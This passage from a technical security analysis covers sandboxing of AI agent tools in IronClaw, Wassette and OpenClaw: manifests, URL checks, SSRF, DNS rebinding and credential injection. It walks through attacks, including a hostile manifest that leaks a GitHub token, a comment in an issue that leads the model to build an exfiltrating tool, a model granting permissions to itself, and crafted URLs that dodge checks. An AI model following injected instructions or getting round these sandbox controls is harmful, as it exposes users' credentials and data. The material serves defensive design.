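        "host": "api.github.com",
        "path_prefix": "/repos/acme/site/",
        "methods": ["GET"]
      }
    ],
    "credentials": {
      "github": {
        "secret_name": "github_token",
        "location": { "type": "bearer" },
        "host_patterns": ["api.github.com"]
      }
    }
  },
  "secrets": { "allowed_names": ["github_token"] }
}
```

In this file, "host" means the destination's domain, not the program that runs the sandbox. The allowlist permits GET requests to paths on api.github.com that start with /repos/acme/site/. Under the credentials part, the host program attaches the secret github_token as a bearer token to requests for that domain. Under the last line, the tool may use or ask about only this secret. The manifest mentions no workspace files or other tools, so the issue reader can't access either.

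Third-party documentation for IronClaw is inconsistent about this format. One page shows the credentials as a list, and another uses different names throughout, such as allowed_hosts and allowed_secrets. The source code of IronClaw 0.24.0 uses an allowlist and named credentials, as above. Version 1.0 is a complete rebuild, so its format may differ.

Some formatting mistakes are safe. If the credentials are a list where the code expects named entries, the loader should reject the manifest and not load the tool. If the allowlist is missing or empty, the tool can't send any requests.

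A misspelled restriction is more dangerous. Suppose the author writes "allowed_methods" instead of "methods" in the allowlist entry. IronClaw parses these files with serde, a Rust library that ignores unknown names by default. IronClaw's own Slack example has no methods line, although posting messages to Slack normally uses POST, so a missing line apparently permits every method. The typo would then turn a read-only grant into one that can also create and edit issues, without producing an error.

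Even the correct manifest permits more than the task needs. The prefix covers everything GitHub's interface offers under acme/site, including source code and pull requests. The narrower prefix /repos/acme/site/issues/ would cover issue 42 and its comments. But GitHub serves the list of all issues at the same path without the final slash, so a tool that also lists issues would need another entry. Authors have a reason to choose the broad prefix, because a grant that is too narrow leads to bug reports, while one that is too wide usually goes unnoticed.

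### The same tool in Wassette

Wassette also denies access by default. Its permissions are in a policy file, and the example in Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* suggests this one for the issue reader:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Reads issues in acme/site"
permissions:
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "api.github.com"
```

This permits the whole domain. The September 2025 copy of the documentation shows no way to limit a network permission to a path or a method. File permissions are more fine-grained, and one example gives a tool read and write access to everything in a workspace folder but read-only access to a single configuration file.

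The policy also doesn't hide the token from the tool. The documented way to supply a key is to grant the tool an environment variable, with a command such as `wassette permission grant environment-variable my-component API_KEY`, which lets the tool read the key. This is still much better than ambient authority, because the issue reader gets the GitHub token and none of the user's other keys. But a hostile issue reader could use the token anywhere on api.github.com, or include it in its output, where the model would read it.

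Wassette users can grant permissions while they work. In an example from Microsoft, a user loads a tool that fetches web pages and asks GitHub Copilot to summarise a post on opensource.microsoft.com. The tool has no access to that domain, so Copilot asks the user to permit it. Once the user agrees, the tool fetches the page and Copilot summarises it. The user knows what the permission is for, which makes the decision easier than judging a list of permissions at installation.

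However, the model can also grant permissions. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists grant-network-permission and grant-environment-variable-permission among Wassette's built-in tools, which the model can call like any others. In the example, Copilot protects the user by asking for confirmation before the call. If a user has set the agent to approve tool calls automatically, a model misled by a web page may be able to grant a hostile tool both a key and a network destination to send it to. It would be safer to let the model request a permission but accept approval only through a channel the model can't use, such as the command line.

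### When the tool's author writes the manifest

IronClaw's developer guide tells tool authors to list the destinations, credentials, rate limits and readable workspace paths in the manifest. This is reasonable because the author knows what the tool needs, but the sandbox is also supposed to protect the user from the author.

Suppose a hostile author publishes an issue reader with a modified manifest. The allowlist contains api.github.com and the author's server, collect.example. The credentials part names github_token and lists both domains for it. When the tool sends a request to collect.example, the request passes the destination check because the domain is on the allowlist, and the host attaches the token. The tool's code never has access to the token, but the author can read it in the server's log.

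The sandbox works as designed throughout this attack. The loader in version 0.24.0 converts the manifest into permissions without anyone's approval. Unless another part of IronClaw restricts the secret to GitHub's domain, the user's only protection is to read the manifest before installing the tool. A new tool can also name a secret that the user stored for an older tool, because IronClaw lets several tools share a credential.

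The host could prevent this by asking the user for the permitted domains when they store the secret. A manifest could then only narrow the list. For well-known services the host could fill in the domain itself, so users wouldn't have to know that GitHub's interface is at api.github.com.

Reviewers need to read the login settings too. The manifest can set the address where the host sends the user's refresh token, a long-lived credential that the host exchanges for new access tokens. A hostile author could enter their own server's address, and the function that reads these settings doesn't check it. The manifest can also name an environment variable from which IronClaw takes a key when the user sets up the tool.

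### When users approve too much

To review a manifest, the user has to know which permissions the tool needs. Many people don't read permission requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the respondents to their online survey answered all the comprehension questions correctly. People who install agent tools may be more technical than phone users were more than a decade ago, but a manifest with path prefixes and credential locations is also harder to read than Android's list.

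Users are less likely to review permission requests carefully when they get many of them. The issue reader needs one domain, so its user makes one decision. A general web-fetching tool needs a new domain for almost every task, and its user soon starts clicking "Continue" without reviewing the request. The permissions also accumulate until someone revokes them. After a month, the fetching tool may have access to a hundred domains, any of which could receive data from it.

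Microsoft's announcement of Wassette notes that agents sometimes need encouragement to deal with a denied request and suggests the prompt "please fix the permission errors." This workaround is practical, but its wording implies that the denial is a fault to remove. A user who routinely gives this instruction will also give it when the denial was correct.

Software could do part of the review. IronClaw already validates the manifests of channels, which are Wasm plugins that connect the agent to chat services. It logs a warning if a setup prompt has fewer than 30 characters or if the user has no link for obtaining a credential. It does not warn about broad permissions. A similar check could flag a credential that goes to more than one company's domain, a missing methods line or a wildcard in the list of secrets. IronClaw's Slack example has the wildcard slack_*, which covers every secret whose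 name starts with slack_, including ones the user adds later.

### Tools that call other tools

Miller distinguishes permission, what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause other programs to do. A tool's manifest lists its permissions, but the user needs to know its authority.

Suppose the issue reader may also call a mail tool to notify the user about urgent issues. The issue reader's allowlist still permits only GET requests to GitHub, but a hostile version can read the private repository and have the mail tool send the contents to a stranger. To spot this risk, a reviewer has to read the manifests of both tools and of any tools that the mail tool can call.

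IronClaw lets a tool call other tools only through aliases, even if it knows their real names. The issue reader calls "notify", and the host looks up which tool this alias stands for. Aliases are the part of IronClaw's interface closest to Dennis and Van Horn's list, because a tool that guesses other names can reach only the entries in its own table. They limit which tools it can call, but not what it can make them do. An alias for a mail function with a fixed recipient would be much safer than one for the general mail tool.

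According to the IronClaw documentation page that lists allowed_hosts, restricting which tools a tool can call "prevents tool-to-tool privilege escalation". But the page's example manifest lets a tool call the built-in http and file_read tools. The http tool blocks private network addresses and requires the user's approval, but the page doesn't say whether it enforces the calling tool's allowlist. If it doesn't, the calling tool can use it to contact any public server that the user approves, and the narrow allowlist in the same manifest provides little protection.

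### Tools that the model writes

An agent can also create its own tools. IronClaw 0.24.0 contains a builder module, and its source code lists building new software and tools as something tools can do. A new Wasm tool needs more than code to use the web or a credential. The third-party guide *building tools* gives developers a project layout that includes a manifest alongside the code.

The sandbox is well suited to code written by a model, because its limits on memory, time and access apply to a faulty program whoever wrote it. The manifest is a bigger problem. If the model writes that too, the list of what the tool needs comes from an untrusted source. An attacker could then use a comment in issue 42 to mislead the model into building a "backup tool" for collect.example, with a manifest that sends the GitHub token there. The attacker would not need to get a malicious tool into a marketplace.

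IronClaw could limit generated tools with a rule from capability systems, where a program can pass on only the capabilities it already has. A new program therefore can't have more authority than the programs that gave it its capabilities. Under this rule, a generated tool could get any permissions the user had already granted for the current task, and anything further would need the user's approval. An agent that could only read acme/site would then be unable to build a tool that contacts collect.example without that approval.

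A simpler rule would give generated tools no credentials until a person has read the manifest. Many useful tools, such as a file format converter, don't need any. IronClaw 0.24.0 also has a list of tools that the agent may not use when it works autonomously. If the builder is on that list, or an operator can add it, a user is at least present when the agent creates a new tool.

### Changes after approval

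A user may approve a harmless tool that reads issues, and someone may later replace it. IronClaw's check of the bytecode's hash should prevent this, because changing even one byte changes the hash.

This check has two gaps. The documented hash covers the bytecode but not the manifest. An attacker who can write to the tools folder can add collect.example to github.capabilities.json without changing github.wasm, so the code still matches its hash. Any program that runs under the user's account can normally make this change, including an MCP server, which IronClaw's developer guide describes as having full system access.

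The documented comparison also uses a hash from IronClaw's database. When IronClaw 0.24.0 loads tools from a folder, the loading function reads both files and passes them on for registration without comparing them to an earlier version. Unless the registration code compares them, a replaced tool gets a new hash the next time the agent starts. Developer mode is deliberately permissive and loads newly compiled tools straight from the build folder.

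Wassette has a similar problem with updates. Its examples load tools from a registry under the tag "latest", which can later point to different code. Microsoft notes that authors can sign their components with a cryptographic key. A signature protects against a stranger who replaces the file, but not against an author who turns hostile or loses control of the key.

Wascap, a library from an older Wasm project, puts the permission list and the bytecode hash into one signed token. Changing either one invalidates the signature, which closes the manifest gap. But the signature shows only who issued the token, so the host would also have to record which token the user approved.

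IronClaw could get most of this benefit by hashing the manifest together with the bytecode and asking the user again when the hash changes. That would add a prompt for every update, and users would probably start to click through those too. The host could skip the prompt when an update's manifest requests nothing new. The new code could still misuse the old permissions, but it couldn't add a destination or a credential without the user's approval.

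## Checking where a request goes

The issue reader's grant permits GET requests under one path on api.github.com, but the tool gives the host its destination as an ordinary string. The host has to work out where the request would go and make sure it goes there. The string may be deliberately confusing. Even a harmless-looking URL can lead to the wrong machine, because a domain's network address can change and servers can redirect a client elsewhere.

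### The check, step by step

A complete check has nine steps. Steps 1 to 5 follow the code that IronClaw 0.24.0 applies to Wasm tools, and step 6 comes from IronClaw's documentation. Steps 7 to 9 come from IronClaw's built-in HTTP tool, which is part of the agent's own program and which the model can call directly.

1. Parse the URL into its scheme, domain and path. Refuse it if it is malformed or the scheme is neither http nor https.
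2. Refuse it if it contains a user name or password.
3. Normalise the path by decoding characters such as %2e (a dot) and resolving "." and "..". Refuse invalid codes and encoded slashes.
4. Refuse it unless the scheme is https.
5. Find an allowlist entry that matches the domain, the path prefix and the method. Refuse the request if there is none.
6. Count the request against the tool's rate limit and refuse it if the tool has used up its allowance.
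7. Look up the domain's network addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS).
8. Refuse the request if any of these addresses belongs to the user's own machine or a private network.
9. Connect to one of these addresses without a second lookup.

A single entry has to match the request on all three points in step 5. A tool that may read from one domain and post to another can't combine the two entries to post to both.

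Here is the check applied to the request for issue 42 and three bad variants, all sent over https:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| `GET api.github.com/repos/acme/site/issues/42` | Passes |
| `GET api.github.com@collect.example/repos/acme/site/issues/42` | Fails at step 2 |
| `GET api.github.com/repos/acme/site/%2e%2e/%2e%2e/globex/plans/issues/1` | Fails at step 5, because the path becomes /repos/globex/plans/issues/1 |
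| `POST api.github.com/repos/acme/site/issues` | Fails at step 5, because the grant permits only GET |

In the second request, everything before the @ is a user name, so the destination is collect.example. A check that only compares the start of the URL with GitHub's domain would let it through. IronClaw's parser identifies the domain correctly, so the request would fail at step 5 anyway. Refusing the user name also protects against the check and the HTTP client parsing the same URL differently.

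Step 3 refuses encoded slashes because some servers treat %2F as a path separator and others as part of a name, and the host can't determine which a given server does. This blocks some legitimate requests. GitLab's API, for example, accepts project names in the form group%2Fproject, so a GitLab tool would have to use the project's numeric ID instead.

### Where the matching is loose

IronClaw decodes each part of the path only once. If a tool writes %252e%252e, the check decodes it to %2e%2e and treats that as an ordinary name. The path still starts with /repos/acme/site/, so it passes. A server that decodes the path twice would read that part as ".." and leave the permitted repository. That would be a fault in the server, but the host could prevent it from mattering by refusing paths that still contain percent codes after decoding.

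The prefix also needs a final slash. IronClaw compares prefixes as plain text when it determines why it refused a request. If it uses the same comparison to decide whether to allow a request, the prefix /repos/acme/site also covers a repository called acme/site-internal.

The check ignores the port, the number that distinguishes the services on one machine. One of IronClaw's tests allows the domain localhost, the user's own machine, and confirms that a request to port 8080 passes. Ignoring the port matters little for api.github.com, but a user who allows localhost so that a tool can reach one local program also lets it contact other programs on the machine.

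### Rate limits

According to its documentation, IronClaw limits each tool to 60 requests a minute and 500 an hour by default, with bursts of up to 10. A tool running at full speed reaches the hourly limit in just over eight minutes. If someone tricks the model into copying every issue in acme/site, the hourly limit slows the copying to 12,000 requests a day. This gives the user some time to notice, but it doesn't help if the attacker wants only one confidential issue.

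Each tool has its own allowance, so a hostile author with three installed tools has three allowances. The author can also override the limits in the manifest.

### Redirects

Steps 7 to 9 deal with server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack in which someone outside a network gets a program inside it to send requests for them. Many local services accept any request from the same machine or network. On several cloud platforms, programs can get temporary credentials for the machine from a service at 169.254.169.254. The host must not let a tool reach such services by accident.

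The easiest way to get around a URL check is a redirect, a reply that tells the client to fetch another URL. Suppose a tool may contact status.example, and that server redirects it to 169.254.169.254. Many HTTP clients follow redirects automatically, but the host has checked only the original URL. ZeroClaw had this bug because its web tool checked the domain and address of only the first URL. The developers rated its severity High and switched off automatic redirects in the commit *fix(security): disable automatic redirects in http_request tool (#624)*. To follow a redirect, the tool now has to send a new request, which goes through the full check.

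A redirect can also leak a credential. Many clients drop the standard Authorization header when a redirect leads to another domain, but they may forward a custom header such as X-API-Key because they don't treat it as a secret.

Refusing redirects causes a problem when an owner renames a repository, because GitHub redirects requests for the old URL to the new one. The issue reader would have to request the new URL itself, and if that falls outside the granted prefix, the user has to change the grant. That seems right, since the user approved access to one named repository.

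### DNS rebinding

An attacker who controls a domain also controls the answers to DNS lookups for it. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker's DNS server first returns a harmless public address, which passes the check. When the HTTP client looks up the name again to connect, it gets 127.0.0.1, the address of the user's own machine.

The built-in HTTP tool of IronClaw 0.5.0 was open to this attack, although it is described in a code comment as preventing rebinding. The tool looked up the domain and checked the addresses, but then passed the URL to a client that looked up the domain again. It also accepted the URL if the first lookup failed, so an attacker's DNS server could bypass the check by not answering the first query.

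Version 0.24.0 of IronClaw closes both gaps. A failed lookup now ends the request, and the tool passes the checked addresses to the client, which connects to them directly, a technique called DNS pinning. The new version also blocks two kinds of address that the old one missed: the range from 100.64.0.0 to 100.127.255.255, which internet providers and some private networks use internally, and IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 notation.

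OpenClaw's browser feature had a DNS rebinding bug, which GitLab's *GHSA-xq94-r468-qwgj* (2026) rates Medium and lists as fixed in version 2026.4.10. Rebinding is hard to prevent in browsers because they normally do their own DNS lookups, so the browser may connect to a different address from the one the agent checked before opening the page.

The https requirement blocks much of this attack. The client requires a certificate for the domain in the URL, and a service on the user's machine won't normally have one for the attacker's domain, so the connection fails before the client sends the request or any credential. The attacker may still learn from the delay whether something is listening at that address. Redirects are probably more dangerous, because they can lead to a plain http URL, where there is no certificate to check.

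### Proxy settings

Companies often route web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections for other programs. Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY. The client sends the domain name to the proxy, which normally looks it up itself, so the connection may go to an address that the agent never checked.

OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) describes this bug in OpenClaw up to version 2026.3.1. OpenClaw checked the destination correctly, but if one of the proxy variables was set, it could connect without DNS pinning. An attacker's URL might then reach internal services that the proxy could access. Version 2026.3.2 keeps the pinning for untrusted URLs. Operators can still send requests for trusted destinations through the proxy, but only by turning on an option marked as dangerous.

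IronClaw's built-in tool may have the same gap. Its HTTP library, reqwest, reads the proxy variables by default, and the function that builds the pinned client in IronClaw 0.24.0 doesn't turn this off. If the gap exists, the certificate check limits the damage.

An agent can avoid the problem by leaving the whole address check to the proxy. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, normally pins addresses itself when it fetches certain documents for logins. If operators declare the proxy trusted, FastMCP skips its own lookup and address check. It also ignores the variable that would exempt some domains from the proxy, so every such request goes through the proxy.

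OpenClaw's *network proxy* recommends a proxy as an optional second defence, since a proxy can check the address immediately before it connects. A proxy also applies one set of rules to all web traffic, so developers don't have to get the check right in each feature. But OpenClaw doesn't supply or certify the proxy, and one without rules against private addresses adds little protection.

### Destinations that arrive later

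Sometimes an agent checks one address and then learns another from the reply. To control a running browser, OpenClaw can ask it for the address of its debugging connection. Bluedot's *Finding a High-Severity Browser Security Issue in OpenClaw* (2026), written by the person who reported the bug, describes how OpenClaw could accept such an address even if its own policy blocked it. The advisory rated the bug's severity 8.5 out of 10, and version 2026.6.6 fixed it. Redirect rules don't catch this case, because the new address is ordinary data in a successful reply. The code that opens the second connection has to run the check again on the new address.

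A different OpenClaw bug sent credentials to a destination the model had chosen. Other parts of OpenClaw log in to its central process, the Gateway. According to GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), the model could supply a Gateway URL on the user's own machine for certain actions, and OpenClaw would send the action there with the real Gateway credentials. An injected instruction could therefore have sent the credentials to a hostile program listening on another port. The attacker would first need such a program on the machine, which helps explain the Medium rating. Version 2026.5.2 fixed the bug.

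A rule that trusts every service on the local machine would have missed this attack. Before sending a credential to a local service, the host has to compare the port as well as the name, but IronClaw's destination check ignores the port.

### Which checks cover IronClaw's Wasm tools

The network security reference for IronClaw (2026), last updated on 18 February, lists different protections for Wasm tools and for the built-in HTTP tool.

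| Protection | Wasm tools | Built-in HTTP tool |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of domains, paths and methods | Yes | No, but the user has to approve requests |
| Requires https | By default | Yes |
| Refuses user names and passwords in URLs | Yes | Not listed |
| Refuses private addresses | Not listed | Yes |
| Checks the addresses from the DNS lookup | Not listed | Yes |
| Refuses redirects | Not listed | Yes |

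The last row may be out of date, because the built-in tool in version 0.24.0 defines a limit of three redirects for simple GET requests. Following redirects is safe only if the tool repeats the lookup and the address check for each new URL.

The source code of the destination check confirms part of the table. The check doesn't look up names, so a public domain name that resolves to a private address would pass it. But a separate part of the host sends the requests for Wasm tools, and it could apply the missing protections. In version 0.5.0, the address check was private to the built-in tool, but in 0.24.0 other parts of IronClaw can use that tool's lookup and pinning functions. This suggests that IronClaw's developers wanted to reuse these functions, but it doesn't show that Wasm requests go through them. The same reference has a checklist for reviewing new code that sends web requests, which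 covers private addresses, DNS rebinding and redirects.

An operator can test this by allowing a domain they control, pointing it at 127.0.0.1 and having a Wasm tool request it. The error should show whether the host refused the address or tried to connect.

The answer matters little for the issue reader, because the tool's author doesn't control GitHub's DNS entries or redirects. It matters more for a tool whose manifest includes the author's own server. If the protections are missing, the author could direct the tool's requests into the user's network, and the tool could read the reply and send it to that server.

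IronClaw's MCP client has none of the built-in tool's address protections. The developers left them out deliberately because the operator chooses the server's URL, and neither the model nor a web page can set it. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine, so banning local addresses would block normal use.

For programs in Docker containers, IronClaw uses a proxy with a list of allowed domains. With HTTPS, the proxy only passes on encrypted data, so it can check the domain but not the path or method. For example, the proxy couldn't restrict an issue reader to acme/site. A Wasm tool gives the host its request before encryption, so the host can check the whole request.

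### Someone else's account on an allowed service

A request to a permitted server can still deliver private data to an attacker, because many services store data for millions of customers under one domain and anyone can open an account.

An example manifest in IronClaw's documentation allows GET and POST requests to *.googleapis.com. This pattern includes Google's cloud storage, where an attacker can create a storage area in a few minutes and then put an access key for it in the tool's code. When the tool has data worth stealing, it uploads them with that key. The request passes all nine steps because the domain is on the allowlist, the addresses are public and the certificate is valid.

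A misled model can do the same with a sound tool if the tool lets it set headers. IronClaw's built-in HTTP tool allows this, so an injected instruction could contain both the attacker's key and the request to use it. The user still has to approve the request, but a familiar domain such as Google's is unlikely to raise suspicion.

The issue reader's grant prevents this attack because GitHub's paths name the owner and the repository. A hostile version of the tool could send the attacker's own token, but it could only make GET requests for acme/site. Under Wassette's policy for this tool, which permits all of api.github.com, it could post the text of issue 42 to the attacker's repository.

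Path rules don't help with services that identify the customer only by the credential. A request to post a Slack message has the same path for every company, and the token determines which company's workspace receives it. For such services, the host should remove any credential the tool supplies and use only its own.

IronClaw does part of this, but its destination check never reads the headers. When the host attaches a credential, IronClaw 0.24.0 overwrites any header of the same name that the tool set. If the grant contains no credential for that domain, the tool's header stays in place at this step. The code also compares header names case-sensitively, so it treats "authorization" and "Authorization" as different names, although HTTP treats them as the same. Unless another part of IronClaw converts the names to the same case, a tool could send its own key alongside the host's, and services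 differ in which one they would accept.

To remove credentials reliably, the host's rules must cover the places where each service accepts them. Storage services often issue signed upload links with the credential in the URL, and some interfaces accept a key in the request body. A strict removal rule would also break tools that exchange a key for a short-lived session token and send that token with later requests, unless the host handles the exchange.

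Even then, the user's credential may let a tool write to places that other people can read. A GitHub token that can create issues in acme/site can often create them in a stranger's public repository too. The host can prevent this only by restricting requests to a narrow path prefix or by asking the user before it sends the request.

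## Injecting credentials in the host

After the destination check, the request for issue 42 still has no GitHub token. The host has to find the token in its store, decrypt it, add it to the request and send the request, without leaving a copy where the tool can read it.

### The encrypted store

IronClaw keeps the user's credentials in a database and encrypts each one with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. Every credential gets its own key. IronClaw calculates this key with HKDF-SHA256, a standard function for deriving keys, from a master key and a salt, which is a random value of 32 bytes:

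```text
key          = HKDF-SHA256(master key, salt, "near-agent-secrets-v1")
stored value = nonce (12 bytes) + ciphertext + tag (16 bytes)
```

The nonce is a random number that the host uses for one encryption only. The tag works like a checksum that nobody can calculate without the key, so if someone changes a single byte of the stored value, decryption fails. The salt isn't secret and sits next to the stored value in the database. Someone who steals a backup learns the names of the credentials and when the agent last used them, but not the credentials themselves.

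The tag doesn't detect when a stored value has been copied to another row. AES-GCM can tie a ciphertext to other data, such as the credential's name and owner, but IronClaw 0.4.0 doesn't use this feature. An attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the master key could copy another user's encrypted GitHub token, with its salt, into a row of their own. The host would decrypt it without an error and attach it to the attacker's requests. This hardly matters on a laptop with one user, but it would be worth fixing on a shared server. The fix would require IronClaw to re-encrypt the existing values.

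### Custody of the master key

IronClaw 0.24.0 looks for the master key first in the environment variable SECRETS_MASTER_KEY and then in the keychain, the operating system's password store. IronClaw's developers recommend the keychain for personal computers and the variable for Docker and automated builds.

The variable brings back the problem of ambient authority, because an MCP server started by the agent could inherit the master key unless IronClaw removes it first. The variable also takes precedence over the key in the keychain. If a user has one left over from an earlier setup, IronClaw uses it and can't decrypt anything it encrypted with the keychain key.

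IronClaw checks only that the master key has at least 32 bytes. A sentence of 32 characters would pass, but HKDF is fast, so an attacker with a stolen backup could try many likely sentences. Keys that IronClaw generates are random and don't have this weakness.

In IronClaw's code, each credential's key depends on the master key, so when a user changes the master key, the host has to decrypt every credential with the old key and encrypt it again with the new one. This contradicts *credential protection*, a page of third-party documentation, which says users can change the master key without re-encrypting their credentials.

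The owner of a rented server can in principle read the memory of any program on it, and so could read the master key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that prevents this by encrypting the memory of selected programs or virtual machines. IronClaw's secrets module has no TEE option, but an operator could run the whole agent inside a TEE. The tools would then run inside the TEE too, so a tool that escaped from the Wasm sandbox could still read the host's memory.

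OpenClaw keeps credentials in a database file that only the owner's account can read, and directs operators with stricter requirements to external vaults. A vault can control who retrieves a token and record each retrieval. But every request to GitHub must include the token itself, so any vault has to release it to the program that builds the request. In IronClaw, the same process builds the request and runs the tools.

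### Matching the token to the destination

The host decrypts a credential only if a tool sends a web request, the destination matches one of the credential's domain patterns, and the tool's manifest allows the credential's name. The request for issue 42 meets all three conditions.

The tool doesn't say which credential it wants. The host chooses one from the destination, so the issue reader can't ask for the GitHub token on a request to a different server. (A hostile manifest can still arrange this, as the collect.example attack showed.)

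In IronClaw 0.4.0, the mapping contains domains but no paths. If a user has one GitHub token for the organisation acme and another for globex, both mappings match every request to api.github.com, and the host cannot tell from them which token belongs to which organisation. The user could work around this by installing two copies of the tool, each with permission for one token. Wildcards can also expose a credential too widely. With the pattern *.example.com, the host sends it to every subdomain, and on a hosting service some of these may belong to customers.

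A user can also give a stored credential an expiry date, after which the host refuses to use it. The date exists only in IronClaw's database, so a stolen copy of the token keeps working until GitHub expires or revokes it.

After each injection, the host updates the time of last use and adds one to a counter. The third-party documentation suggests using this record to check which tools accessed which secrets, but neither field contains a tool's name. If several tools share github_token, an unusual jump in the counter shows that something is wrong but not which tool caused it.

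### The request before and after injection

The issue reader passes the request to the host as the arguments of a function call. With the signature in IronClaw's interface file, the call looks roughly like this:

```text
http-request(
  method:       "GET",
  url:          "https://api.github.com/repos/acme/site/issues/42",
  headers-json: {"Accept": "application/vnd.github+json",
                 "User-Agent": "issue-reader"},
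  body:         none,
  timeout-ms:   none
)
```

The host turns these arguments into an HTTP request and adds one line:

```http
GET /repos/acme/site/issues/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Accept: application/vnd.github+json
User-Agent: issue-reader
Authorization: Bearer ghp_exampletoken
```

The second version exists only in the host's memory. The tool gets GitHub's reply, not the request that the host sent.

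The host scans the request for secrets before adding the token, because a later scan would find that token. clawbox, another proxy for Wasm tools and containers, uses the same order. It checks the allowlist, scans for leaks, checks the network address and then injects the credential. This order also keeps the token encrypted if the request fails an earlier check.

### Erasing the token from memory

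IronClaw overwrites the decrypted token with zeros as soon as the host has finished with it. Compilers often remove writes to memory that is never read again, so IronClaw uses the zeroize library, whose writes the compiler has to keep. The type that holds the token prints "[REDACTED]" if a developer accidentally includes it in a debug message.

However, erasing the original token doesn't erase every copy. To build the header, the host has to combine "Bearer " with the token in a new string, and the HTTP and encryption libraries may copy that string into their own buffers. The Rust library that wraps the token, secrecy, also doesn't lock the memory, so the operating system may write the token to disk when memory runs short.

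The master key stays in the host's memory for as long as the agent can decrypt credentials. A tool that broke out of the sandbox through a bug like the one in Cranelift could take the master key without waiting for a GitHub request, then use it with the host's database connection to decrypt everything the user has stored. The erasure is still useful against smaller accidents, such as a crash report that contains part of the process's memory.

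### Where an injected credential can resurface

Services accept credentials in different parts of a request, and IronClaw supports five of these locations. The choice of location affects how easily a copy of the credential ends up somewhere else.

| Place of insertion | Example | Where a copy can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer header | `Authorization: Bearer TOKEN` | Logs that include headers |
| Basic authentication | `Authorization: Basic BASE64` | The same logs, in an encoding that anyone can reverse |
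| Custom header | `X-API-Key: KEY` | The same logs, and another domain after a redirect |
| Query parameter | `/weather?api_key=KEY` | Server logs, proxy logs and error messages |
| URL path | `/v2/KEY/blocks` | The same places as a query parameter |

The Authorization header is usually the safest place for a credential. Web servers normally log the URL of each request but not its headers, and developers of logging software know that this header contains secrets. Basic authentication uses the same header to send a user name and password encoded in Base64. The encoding offers no protection, but it means that a search for the plain password won't find it.

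IronClaw 0.22.0 hides the values of fields called authorization, x-api-key, access_token and about fifteen other names. It also has a list of telltale parts of names, such as "secret" and "credential". These lists cover most services, but they can miss a credential in a custom header because a service can give its header any name.

A credential in the URL is harder to contain because programs often print URLs. The documentation of reqwest, IronClaw's HTTP library, warns that error messages may include the full URL with any API key in it. For example, a weather tool might call a service that takes its key as a query parameter. The host adds the key to the URL, and if the request times out, reqwest produces an error that contains the key.

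The http-request function returns network errors to the tool as text. If the host passed on reqwest's message unchanged, a hostile weather tool could make its own request fail and read the key from the URL in the message. The tool chooses the timeout, so it could easily cause a failure by setting it to one millisecond. The leak scan might catch the key, but removing the URL before passing on the error is more reliable, and reqwest has a method for this.

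IronClaw's container proxy makes this mistake. When a request fails, version 0.24.0 returns "Request failed:" and reqwest's error message to the container. The damage is limited because this proxy can add credentials only to unencrypted HTTP requests, which few services still accept.

Keys in the URL path are the worst case for redaction because they have no name next to them. *Module redact*, from the blockchain company Espresso Systems, handles providers that put the API key in the path by keeping the server's name and deleting everything after it. Even this needs special cases, because Rust programs can print a URL with the server and path as separate fields, which a search for complete URLs misses.

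For keys in the path, IronClaw replaces a placeholder the tool has written. According to a code comment, this also works in the request body. Replacing text in the body is risky if the tool can choose where the placeholder goes. A tool with permission to write GitHub comments could put the placeholder in a comment, and the host would publish the token there. A host can prevent this by accepting the placeholder only in one specified field and refusing any request that contains it elsewhere.

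The server may repeat the credential in its response, wherever the host puts it in the request. This is called reflection, and only the scan of the response can stop the credential from reaching the tool.

### Why containers make injection harder

In the Wasm design, the host receives the issue reader's request before encryption, so it can check the path and inject the credential simply by adding a header.

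A program in a container normally encrypts its requests and sends them through a tunnel that the host's proxy opens, so the proxy can't add anything to them. There are several ways around this.

| Method | What the program holds | What the program needs | Can the host check the path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasm host function | No credential | Compilation to Wasm | Yes |
| Encrypted tunnel | The real credential | Nothing special | No |
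| TLS interception | No credential | Trust in the proxy's certificates | Yes |
| Local sidecar | No credential | A local address for the service | Yes |
| Placeholder token | A token that only the proxy accepts | Usually trust in the proxy's certificates | Yes |

### The encrypted tunnel

IronClaw 0.24.0 does not inject credentials into HTTPS requests from containers. According to a comment in the code, developers should instead have the container fetch the credentials it needs from the host and store them in environment variables. The code in the container then holds the real GitHub token, as an ordinary OpenClaw skill does.

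This is still better than giving the container every credential. According to IronClaw's security documentation, each job gets its own access token for the host and can fetch only the secrets granted to that job. IronClaw revokes the access token when the job ends, but it doesn't revoke the GitHub token, so if a hostile program sent a copy of the GitHub token elsewhere, that copy still works.

### TLS interception

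A proxy can read and change HTTPS traffic, which is encrypted with TLS, by presenting itself to the program as the destination server. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, describes this method. When the agent sends a request to api.github.com, the proxy checks the domain against its rules, then answers with a temporary certificate for that domain, issued by a certificate authority inside the sandbox. The program encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts it and adds the credential. A proxy of this kind then forwards the request to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

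The program accepts the temporary certificate only if the proxy's certificate authority is on its list of trusted authorities. Many programming languages and applications keep their own lists, so adding the authority can require changing several settings. Programs that use certificate pinning accept only one particular certificate or authority for a service, so they reject the proxy's certificate even if its authority is on the list. devsandbox, a small open-source sandbox, lets users turn interception off for such programs, but credential injection then stops working for HTTPS.

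Interception gives the host back the control it has in the Wasm design. zerobox, another sandbox proxy, uses it to apply its rules to requests inside a tunnel. But interception also exposes all the traffic to the proxy in plain text, including private data unrelated to credentials. The proxy must also verify the real server's certificate, because the program can no longer do so. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the programs that trust that authority.

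Cloud companies now sell this as a service. Cloudflare announced in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (April 2026) that customers can intercept HTTPS traffic from its sandboxes, add credentials and set different rules for each sandbox.

### A local sidecar

A sidecar is a helper container that runs next to the main one and shares its network. The program sends its request to the sidecar at a local address, so nobody has to imitate GitHub's certificate. The sidecar adds the credential and makes its own HTTPS connection to the service.

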